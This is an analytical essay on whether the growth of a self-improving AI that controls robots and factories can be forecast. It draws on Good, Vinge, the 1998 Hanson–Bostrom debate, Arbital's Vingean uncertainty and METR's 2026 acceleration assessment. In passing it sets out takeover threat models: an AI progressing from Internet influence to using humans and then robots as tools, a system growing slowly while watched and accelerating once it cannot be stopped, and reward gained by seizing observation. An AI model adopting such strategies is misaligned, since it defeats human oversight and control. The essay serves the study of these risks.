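# Can the Growth of a Self-Improving System Be Forecast After It Controls Its Own Machinery?

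## Self-improving systems and the machinery they might acquire

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation speeding up the next. The takeoff is the period in which such a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The result would be a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In some accounts, the system also gains control of robots, factories and laboratories and uses them to build machines of its own invention. These accounts claim that it then grows in ways no human could forecast or, in the stronger versions, even understand.

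### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good had the idea on paper by 1959, in a report on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. Stafforini reproduces the passage in an online collection of quotations: once people have a good enough machine they can set it to designing a better one, an "explosion" follows, and machines take over all the problems of science and technology. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still cite. It runs in four steps:

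1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step needs explaining, because a machine that designs better than people can't necessarily design something better than itself. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is roughly the best that people can design. A designer better than people should be able to exceed that limit, and so design a machine better than itself. This argument supports one generation of improvement. Whether a long run of generations follows depends on how much design ability each improvement adds, which the definition in step 1 doesn't specify.

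Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies this quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, as the key issue and remarks that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. A toy calculation shows how much growth depends on these returns. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor. If every generation halves the time, the delays are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. No physical system could complete that series, but it shows why Good used the word "explosion". Suppose instead that each generation takes 10% longer than the one before because the easy improvements have already been made. The first ten successors then take about 16 years and the next ten about 41. Good's four steps are compatible with either case.

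Other critics doubt the picture of one machine designing the next. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that new tools are made using an enormous collection of existing ones. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that people already use their latest technology to build its successor. In his book-length debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about tools that help to make other tools. None of this rules out acceleration, but it suggests that the self-improving system is closer to an economy, much of which is physical, than to a single mind.

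Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, quoted the passage in a 1993 essay and concluded that what comes after such a machine is unknowable.

### Designs need something to build them

Good's argument concerns design. With software, designing a product is nearly the same as making it. Engineers start a training run on existing computers and have the successor weeks or months later. But a better motor or lathe is only a file until people mine the ore, cast the parts, and ship and assemble them. So a system could get vastly better at designing things while the world outside the data centre changed little.

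Software faces this problem too, because it runs on chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated the issue in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and that fabrication remains the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips. Lee asked what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is held by particular people who know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will have already trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that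 the systems will be capable enough to recover it by trial and error. Both replies seem reasonable, but both require a system that already has access to the equipment, either directly or through people.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, argues that the self-reinforcing growth of physical industry will start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. A cycle of software improvement takes months, while a cycle of robots building factories takes years.

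### Internet, humans, robots

Michael Anissimov's chapter "Threshold Leaps in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), describes how an AI might gain the use of physical machinery. Anissimov, a futurist and former media director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the premise that an AI might have millions of processors, each hundreds of millions of times faster than a biological neuron. He writes in the abstract that the main objective for such a system "on a growth tangent" would be to progress from influence over the Internet to using humans as tools, and eventually to using robots as tools. He offers this as a replacement for the older focus on molecular nanotechnology, which he considers too speculative a basis for mass manufacturing.

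The robots in this sequence don't need to be intelligent themselves. Anissimov notes that a robot with an Internet connection could draw on the full cognitive resources of the core AI, as far as bandwidth and computing budgets allow. If that is right, poor robot brains stop being an obstacle as soon as a superintelligence exists, and the remaining constraint is the number and quality of robot bodies. Cotra leans toward thinking that brains are the main thing holding humanoid robots back today, which makes the robot step look quick. Lee puts more weight on the difficulty of building bodies with hands that can grip without crushing, motors that last, and repairs that don't cost more than the work is worth, which makes the step look slow.

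The step before it, humans as tools, is less exotic than it sounds. Lee grants that an AI could in principle run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. (He hopes nobody would put up with it.)

The sequence in the abstract extends to robots. In the introduction to the volume, Blackford reports Anissimov's position that the change would be "sharp, sudden, and rapid", with extraordinary variation in design once powerful AIs join AI research programmes. This variation matters here because a system that varies its designs will eventually vary the designs of its machines.

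### Three phases

Anissimov divides the growth into steps by what the system controls. Forethought has a similar list for industry, from AI-directed human labour through autonomous robot factories to nanotechnology. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask who designed the machinery.

In the first phase, the system grows through software, improving its own code and training methods on whatever computers it has. In the second phase, it grows with acquired machinery, meaning the existing robots, factories, laboratories and computers that it has come to control. In the third phase, it grows with machinery that it has designed itself. A plant full of today's robot arms belongs to the second phase, even if the system runs every arm and uses them to build more of the same model. The third phase begins when the plant makes a new kind of arm that the system designed. The border between these two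 phases is blurry because anyone who runs a factory soon starts modifying its equipment. The phases also overlap because software goes on improving throughout.

The dispute is about the third phase. For acquired machinery, a forecaster can start from known figures, such as roughly how long a chip plant takes to build, how much power a robot draws and how often its joints wear out, even if the resulting forecast has wide error bars. No such figures exist for machinery that nobody has yet designed, and some writers conclude that forecasting has to stop there.

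### How far things had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 the first phase had started, under human control, and the second had barely started. The best outside evidence on research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on an 11-week investigation at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Physical production still depends on people almost everywhere. Cotra guesses that it takes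 tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and the humanoid robots that might replace some of them number in the thousands or tens of thousands and aren't yet very useful.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true value behind the twofold figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a roadmap. In his reading of the findings, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development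 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, AI is speeding up the research by an amount that is hard to determine, and can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In an informal Slack poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at around 12 times. METR rightly treated that as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

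There is open disagreement about what to extrapolate from this. Cotra (2026), who had no part in her colleagues' investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real research work. He finds that the tasks it can complete there are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. The two positions are closer than they look. METR itself concedes that its index covers tasks whose answers are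 easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The doubling is probably real for those tasks and uncertain for messier ones, and Cotra's extrapolation depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds.

METR also saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. The finding is about the development of models. For machinery, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, even in mines and power stations. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

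That is a big gap, but Cotra and Lee can at least argue about it in numbers, because they know to track how many humanoid robots manufacturers build, how good the hands get, and what repairs cost. They are vaguer about new kinds of machine, for which neither has a production curve to point to. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory work toward small, self-replicating, partly biological devices, and finds it hard to give that a very low probability. Lee suspects that enough smart AIs would figure something out, perhaps only after decades.

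### The two claims

People often claim both that we won't understand a self-improving system in the third phase and that we won't be able to forecast its growth, but neither claim implies the other. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well and still can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next month. Bakers could predict how fast dough would rise thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

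The first claim is that humans can know nothing useful in advance about how fast or how far a system will grow in the third phase, once it builds machinery of its own design. Good came close to this claim in 1965. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought his own theory would partly explain its behaviour. But he wrote of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

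The second claim is that people could not understand what such a system can do, even with the finished machinery in front of them. Broderick's introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* makes a version of this claim in passing, when he asks whether anyone could still enforce friendship between humans and AIs once the AIs "pass beyond human comprehension in their abilities and potential".

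## What it means to say the growth cannot be forecast

People usually state the claim that nobody can forecast the third phase as a bare conclusion. The argument behind it seems to be this:

1. The system gains control of existing machinery.
2. It uses that machinery to design and build further machines, by methods that people don't know.
3. If people can't foresee the designs, they can't foresee the growth.

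So nobody can forecast the third phase.

Premise 1 is a prediction about events, and the argument assumes it. Premise 2 is easier to believe than it sounds. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of showing an air conditioner design to someone in 1517. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. Nobody in 1517 knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, so nobody could have recognised the drawings as a way to cool a house. If five centuries of human work can produce designs like that, a system that reasons far better than people probably can too. But once the machine was running, the person from 1517 would have noticed the room getting cold, and could have measured the change without understanding the method.

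That leaves premise 3, which later sections test. It goes from ignorance of what the machines will be to ignorance of how fast they will multiply, and it isn't obvious that this step is valid. The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people currently know little about the period after takeoff. On the strong reading, called strong unpredictability, nobody can know anything useful about that period in advance, however hard they study. The weak reading is plainly true, but people sometimes defend it and then talk as if they had established the strong one.

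### Vinge's wall

Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is the best-known source for the strong reading. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future" were writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it much sooner.

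In the essay, the wall describes a difficulty that novelists have, though people quote it as a claim about forecasting in general. A novelist can't write a scene without particular machines and characters, but estimating how much steel or electricity the machines will use requires much less detail. Vinge himself forecast a good deal about what lies beyond the wall. He expected progress to become much more rapid, with still more intelligent entities arriving at ever shorter intervals, and he listed human extinction as one possibility. He also advised readers that the best guesses about the period would come from considering the nature of minds that are more than just fast versions of ours. If he had thought that nothing about the period was knowable, he would have had no reason to prefer some guesses to others.

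The strong claim has since been named the Event Horizon Thesis. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012), an entry in the online forum's wiki, defines it as the view that superintelligence will bring results alien and unpredictable in a way that other technological advances are not. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* compares the warning signs of an abrupt takeoff with those of an avalanche or earthquake, and calls such an event "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". His comparison is mostly about the onset. Seismologists can't name the date of the next earthquake, but they can still say a lot about how the ground will shake.

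### The argument in 1998

Robin Hanson organised the first sustained criticism of the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts that he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good. Thirteen did, though Good did not. Vinge replied to them, and everyone then argued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for technological optimists. Eight of the commentaries later appeared together under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2000).

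One of the eight is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*. He thought that people used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things:

- Verticality, a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability, a point beyond which we can predict nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

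Bostrom took Vinge to believe all three claims, Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and asked which of them belonged to the definition. The choice matters because any one can hold without the others. Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress, but he thought the design problems would be too large for a singularity. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, suggested that for most people the unpredictable part had already arrived, since nobody had a good model of the mixture of people and machines driving progress. Bostrom was also "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold even if Verticality and Superintelligence did.

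He also pointed out that the claim is strong, because it means that nobody can have such knowledge, not just that nobody has it yet. The exception for physics is a large one when the subject is machinery, since motors, furnaces and molecular machines all obey physical law, and much of engineering consists of deducing what follows from it. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) noted that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on the observer. It would not occur for an observer who found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if computing power were exploding.

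Anders Sandberg sorted the meanings differently, in a list that Broderick reports in Brin and colleagues. In the Transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. The Inflexion Point is where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which "we can't predict or understand much" because things get too weird.

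The Inflexion Point is itself a forecast about growth, so at least one established meaning of "singularity" assumes that forecasters can say something about the shape of the curve. The Wall treats prediction and understanding as the same thing, a confusion that the case of the bakers and their yeast should warn against. It also has "much" where Bostrom's definition has "nothing", so it falls short of strong unpredictability. Sandberg's later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings in three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Most of the paper compares equations for growth. Sandberg doesn't ask anyone to take their predictions too literally, and thinks they are mainly useful for showing how the outcome changes when the assumptions do.

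Hanson objected to the image of a wall. He wrote that he saw no sharp horizon and that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog. If there is a wall, forecasts work up to some date and are worthless after it, whereas in fog they get gradually worse with distance. A forecaster in fog can reasonably give wide error bars for the third phase and wider ones for whatever follows.

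Vinge's response was milder than the 1993 essay. He said that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still found this "mild form" of the claim very credible. Vinge had compared us to goldfish, but Hanson argued that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. He still supported the strong version by intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He did want "singularity" to convey a prediction horizon, but as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary,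 which leaves open whether a more complicated model would work.

Vinge defended only the claim that progress would be less understandable than before, and held the rest of his "opaque wall" view as an intuition. On the email list, preserved in part in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he also ranked his scenarios from most to least probable, though he called the exercise "really foolish". He put a very hard takeoff first, then no singularity at all because people never learn to manage the complexity of software, and then gentler routes. At about this point Hanson gave up, with the words "O.K. Uncle", and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

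The programmer Hal Finney argued on the same list that people might predict some of what posthumans do without coming close to understanding their thoughts. Insects understand nothing about people, but a butterfly avoids large animals. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, this rule predicts human behaviour quite well in the terms a butterfly cares about. Lice and fleas do even better. This does show that prediction is possible across an enormous gap in ability. But the insects got their rules from a very long history of natural selection around large animals, and a creature can meet us with no useful rule, as the dodo did.

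### Five things a forecast could be about

The 1998 discussion often stalled because people meant different things by predicting the future after takeoff. At least five are worth keeping apart:

1. The exact designs: what each new machine is and how it works.
2. The order of technologies: which of them arrive before which others.
3. The rate of growth: how fast the stock of machines, or its output, increases. One convenient measure is the doubling time, the time a stock of machines takes to double.
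4. The end state: where the process settles when it stops changing much.
5. The outer limits: what no machine can do, whoever designs it.

Under Premise 3, a forecaster who fails to predict the designs must also fail to predict the rate of growth. Hanson estimated a growth rate on the email list without mentioning a design. He granted, for the sake of argument, that total computing power would drive growth, and that it would keep increasing at its current pace even when computers dominated the economy. That gave him a doubling time of perhaps two years, or growth of about 41% a year, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Both assumptions may be wrong, but a critic can dispute them without knowing what the computers will look like.

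Knowing a system's design doesn't guarantee that its growth can be forecast. Concorde's makers knew its design in every detail, yet they expected to sell far more than the 20 they built.

A forecaster can be unsure of the order in which technologies will arrive without being unsure of the later outcome. Bostrom thought it was an open question whether superintelligence or nanotechnology would come first, but he also believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other. If he is right, a forecaster could have no idea which will arrive first and still be fairly confident that both will exist.

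Sometimes we can also forecast where a process will end but not how fast it will get there, and sometimes we can forecast the speed but not the end. A stone rolling down a rough hillside will end up at the bottom, but nobody can say when, or which rocks it will hit. In the first weeks of an epidemic, doctors can measure how fast cases double but have little idea how many people will eventually fall ill. In his commentary, Bostrom forecasts an end state. If the first superintelligence keeps the values its creators give it and has the technology to reshape the world to suit them, the world should settle into the state that best satisfies those values. Each plausible set of values therefore corresponds to one possible end state. The forecast leaves out how long this takes, and Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out what such a state would physically look like. It also assumes that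 the creators succeed in passing on their values, which in 2026 looks much less safe than he made it sound. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, he still holds that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, gave the best examples of outer limits in Brin and colleagues. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages back in time, which is a strong reason to think that nobody can. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Neither result required a guess about future machines. Vinge had suggested that any goal humans could state, and whose success they could measure, might become attainable after the Singularity, but he conceded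 that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not.

Sandberg's overview gives a physical limit on growth. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light c for a time t reaches a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3, so in the long run its physical resources can grow no faster than the cube of time. After 100 years of such expansion, the volume can increase by at most about 3% in the following year. After 1,000 years the figure is 0.3%. The limit holds for every possible design, so growth is not completely unpredictable. It also rules out doubling every month for a decade, which would turn one kilogram of machines into about 10³⁶ kilograms, far more than the mass of all the stars within ten light years. But it barely constrains the first year, when doubling every month and doubling every 20 years would both be well within the limit.

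### Nielsen's test

Most predictions concern events less certain than tomorrow's sunrise. Nielsen proposed calling an event predictable when we don't assign equal probabilities to its possible outcomes, which makes predictability a matter of degree. With two possible outcomes, a forecaster who can only say 50–50 has no forecast, one who says 60–40 has a weak one, and one who says 95–5 has a good one.

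His example is the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be certain of the winner beforehand, but the available information justified a very high probability for Clinton, who won. Individual states were harder to forecast. Clinton carried Georgia in 1992 but lost it to Dole in 1996 by about one percentage point, so a careful forecaster would have been close to 50–50 there. The national result was easier because Clinton could lose several close states and still win. Similarly, a forecaster might be unsure which of a hundred new machines will work but fairly sure of their total output, provided that the total doesn't depend on one of them.

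The meaning of "equal probabilities" in this test depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster claims to know only that the doubling time of third-phase machines lies between 1 and 10 years, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. The chance of a doubling time under two years is then 1 in 9, or 11%. A second forecaster claims to know only the same range, but treats every growth rate within it as equally likely. At a steady rate g the stock doubles in 0.693/g years, so the rates run from 0.069 to 0.693 per year, and a doubling time under two years means a rate above 0.347. The chance of that is 56%, about five times the first forecaster's figure, although both started from the same information.

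Nobody can assign equal probabilities under every description of the outcomes at once, so a defender of strong unpredictability has to say which probabilities are supposed to be equal. A test of forecastability that requires only uneven probabilities can be too easy to pass, since any probability distribution is uneven under some description. The useful question is whether evidence or physics should shift our probabilities on something we care about, such as whether the doubling time is nearer a month or a decade.

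Weather can be unpredictable in its details while its averages stay predictable. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow, and after about two weeks a forecast for a particular day is little better than the seasonal average. Yet it is nearly certain that Chicago will be warmer next July than next January. The seasonal average depends mainly on sunlight, which astronomers can calculate, and hardly at all on where this week's storms are. Premise 3 would fail in the same way if the growth of a machine population depended mainly on something like its energy supply, and only weakly on the details of each machine. The comparison makes forecasting machine growth look a bit easier than it is, however, because climatologists have long records as well as physics, and there are no records for machines that nobody has designed.

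A bacterial colony is a closer comparison because it is a stock of machines that copies itself. In warm, rich broth, *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. A microbiologist can't say which cell will divide next or which mutations will appear, and assigns nearly equal probabilities to a vast number of possibilities. The same microbiologist can forecast the colony's size. After three hours at that rate, each original cell has become 512 through nine doublings. A cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so if the flask holds enough food for 5 grams of bacteria, a single cell's descendants will reach that limit after about 42 doublings, or 14 hours. (With unlimited food they would weigh some 4,700 tonnes by the end of the first day.) Sandberg's overview includes a standard equation for growth up to a limit, which he applies to knowledge: X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the present amount, K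 the ceiling and r a constant. Growth is almost exponential while X is far below K, and it stops as X approaches K. Anyone who knows r, K and the starting amount can draw the whole curve.

None of this requires knowledge of how the cell works. Jacques Monod was measuring the growth curves of bacteria in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, so he forecast the growth of machines whose design he did not know. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. But Monod could measure the doubling time because he had bacteria. A defender of the argument can accept the example and reply that nobody has third-phase machines to measure. The forecaster must therefore get r and K either from the physics that any machine must obey or from the machines that already exist.

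## Two arguments that it cannot be forecast

Either of two arguments, if it worked, would show in advance that the search for r and K is hopeless. The first is that the system will be a much better planner than we are, and nobody can foresee what such a planner will do. The second is that the system's growth will depend on its discoveries, and nobody can know today what people or machines will only find out later.

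### Predicting a better player

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. Hardly anyone plays that well, so hardly anyone can predict its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the general rule that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for perfect play, so anyone who has mastered it already knows the best moves, and a more intelligent player can't find better ones.

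A reader of that entry objected that people could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and so predict every move. They could, given enough time. But Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second, and a person checking one position per second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. Reproducing a three-minute move would take over 1,100 years. So the principle concerns forecasts made in time by people without a comparable machine.

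A novice can forecast something about Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the novice writes down a probability for every legal move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a novice who knows nothing can put 5% on each. Those forecasts are well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves happens. RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using the novice's probabilities. If the novice gave a move 5%, RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time.

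The novice therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players in every position, but different forecasts of the result. The novice expects to lose to Deep Blue but has a good chance of beating RandomBlue, which only plays the novice's guesses.

The novice should also react to surprises in opposite ways. Deep Blue plays a move because it rated that move above all the others, so if the move looks terrible, the novice has probably missed something and is in more trouble than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the lottery has landed on a bad one and the novice should win sooner. This reasoning can misfire. Late in the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that baffled Kasparov, who reportedly put it down to very deep calculation. One of the machine's programmers later blamed a bug that had made it choose at random. For one move Kasparov was playing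 RandomBlue. (He won the game anyway.)

Only forecasters with limited computing power, which includes all real ones, can combine identical forecasts of every move with opposite forecasts of the result. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of a win is the sum over all the games that end in one, so identical forecasts of the moves should give the same forecast of the result. But a game with 40 moves a side and about 30 options at each turn can go in roughly 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, ways, and nobody can do that sum. A novice with unlimited computing power could do it, but could also calculate Deep Blue's actual moves and would have no use for the 5% guesses.

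The novice does know how Deep Blue's moves relate to good moves. Similarly, suppose a maze has ten forks with one correct turn at each, and a visitor has no idea which turns are correct. The visitor gives 50–50 odds that an experienced guide will turn left at the next fork, and the same odds that a tossed coin will come up "left". But the visitor can still expect the guide to get out, while the coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking every turn correctly.

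Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a similar example, in which he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. He also compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for either player, so his belief that Kasparov is better shows only in whom he expects to win. Being unsure of a smarter agent's moves but fairly sure of what they will achieve is called Vingean uncertainty.

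The argument from the smarter planner shows that people can't forecast the system's exact designs, but not that they can't forecast its results, which is what premise 3 requires. Even the designs are partly predictable. For example, a far better engineer than any human will probably still make pipes out of something that holds its shape.

### From the chessboard to the factory

Growth is harder to forecast than chess, though, and some of what makes the Deep Blue forecast work is missing.

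Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued about whether the effect needs intelligence. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path off the bumpers and still ends up in the hole. Another gave the good answer that the probabilities of the single bounces are enough to work out that the ball reaches the bottom, whereas with Kasparov the forecaster also has to know that he is trying to win. The forecasts about the bacterial colony and Chicago's summers are of the pinball kind, but the forecast about Deep Blue depends on a goal, enough ability to reach it, and rules that don't change.

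Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of chess, whose rules are fixed. A novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. A system with factories isn't confined in that way. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds designs by variation and selection) to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The output oscillated, as a forecast of success would have predicted, but the experimenters didn't get the device they had asked for, because it would have had nothing to amplify without the computers. A forecast based on a system's goal holds for the goal as the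 system measures it, which may differ from the goal the forecaster had in mind.

Often nobody will know the system's goal, but Arbital notes that people may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies, the things it does on the way to its goal, than of the goal itself. Soares and Fallenstein cite Stephen Omohundro for the claim that more resources help with nearly all goals. For example, more computers and electricity would help a system prove theorems or make paperclips. That is a decent reason to expect growth from a system whose goal is unknown. The exceptions include modest goals that the system can achieve with what it has. Even a correct forecast that a system wants resources wouldn't give its growth curve, because a system that people are watching might do best by growing slowly for years and speeding up once nobody can stop it.

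Being able to predict who will win a chess game doesn't let us predict a growth rate either. A game has three possible results, while a doubling time could be a week or a decade. A novice who is sure to lose to Deep Blue can't predict whether the game will last 15 moves or 50. Yudkowsky's passenger is sure he will reach the airport, but to predict when, he needs to know the distance and the speed of the traffic. Knowing how clever the driver is barely helps.

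Knowing that a system is capable and aims to grow does help a little. The fastest possible time for a route is only a lower limit on a bad driver's time, but it is a fair estimate of a good driver's. Similarly, if somebody could work out the fastest growth that materials and energy allow, that figure should be close to a forecast for an excellent system, though only a ceiling for a clumsy one. It is doubtful that anybody could do this for the third phase, because the limits that physics sets for all machines may be far above what any machine can reach in practice.

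How well a system's success can be forecast also depends on its opponent. It was easy to forecast that Deep Blue would beat a novice, but it would have been impossible to forecast the winner between Deep Blue and an identical copy. If a system competes with others of similar ability for the same ore and power, or if governments resist it effectively, a forecaster can infer much less from its intelligence about how large it will get. The combined growth of the competing systems might still be forecastable, and Bostrom expected some behaviour of competing agents to follow from ordinary economic reasoning.

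### Bostrom's tracks

In 1998, Bostrom also forecast end states by working from goals to results. He called this the track hypothesis, because each set of values that the first superintelligence might have puts events on a track to its own end state. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people at the time, so a forecaster can list the possible tracks even without knowing which one the world will take.

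The hypothesis assumes that the system's values stay fixed. Bostrom thought they would, and that people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to "revolt" and choose a worthier purpose are projecting human psychology onto it. There is a good argument that the values would stay fixed. A system that wants X can foresee that if it came to want Y, there would be less X, so it has a reason to avoid the change.

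The weak point comes earlier, when the builders try to give the system their values. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Such a system could arise without anyone wanting it, though, as Bird and Layzell's radio did. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people state their goals in high-level terms such as "flourishing humans", which are hard to specify formally. They add that an agent may score well on an observed reward by seizing control of what it observes.

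If the values come out wrong, the world may end up on a track that isn't on the forecaster's list. Suppose there are five equally likely sets of human values and the builders have a 70% chance of passing theirs on correctly. Each of the five tracks then gets 14%, and the remaining 30% is spread over an enormous number of end states that nobody has written down. Bostrom allowed for accidents but treated them as serious mistakes and otherwise set them aside, so his forecast is only as reliable as the builders' 70% chance of success. He also predicted that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That prediction depends less on the builders' success, because a superintelligence built to make park benches would need matter as much as a philanthropic one.

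### The system can't foresee its successors either

Vinge's Principle applies to any agent that builds a better one, and so to the system itself. Soares and Fallenstein, crediting Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), explain that a parent agent can't check what its successor would do in every scenario. If it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. So the parent has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact inputs, internal states or actions.

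Arbital adds that in the formal theory of such agents these details may appear only inside quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". The parent can't reason that the successor will do A in one situation and B in another. It has to show something like "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b serves the goal".

That is hard to prove. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal. The parent can then conclude that a proof will exist, but it must also establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the parent has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system of this kind can't do that in general. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. The parent could require each successor to use weaker axioms than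 its own, but that is a poor basis for a long series of improvements. Soares and Fallenstein mention partial solutions, but also note that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts at probabilistic versions.

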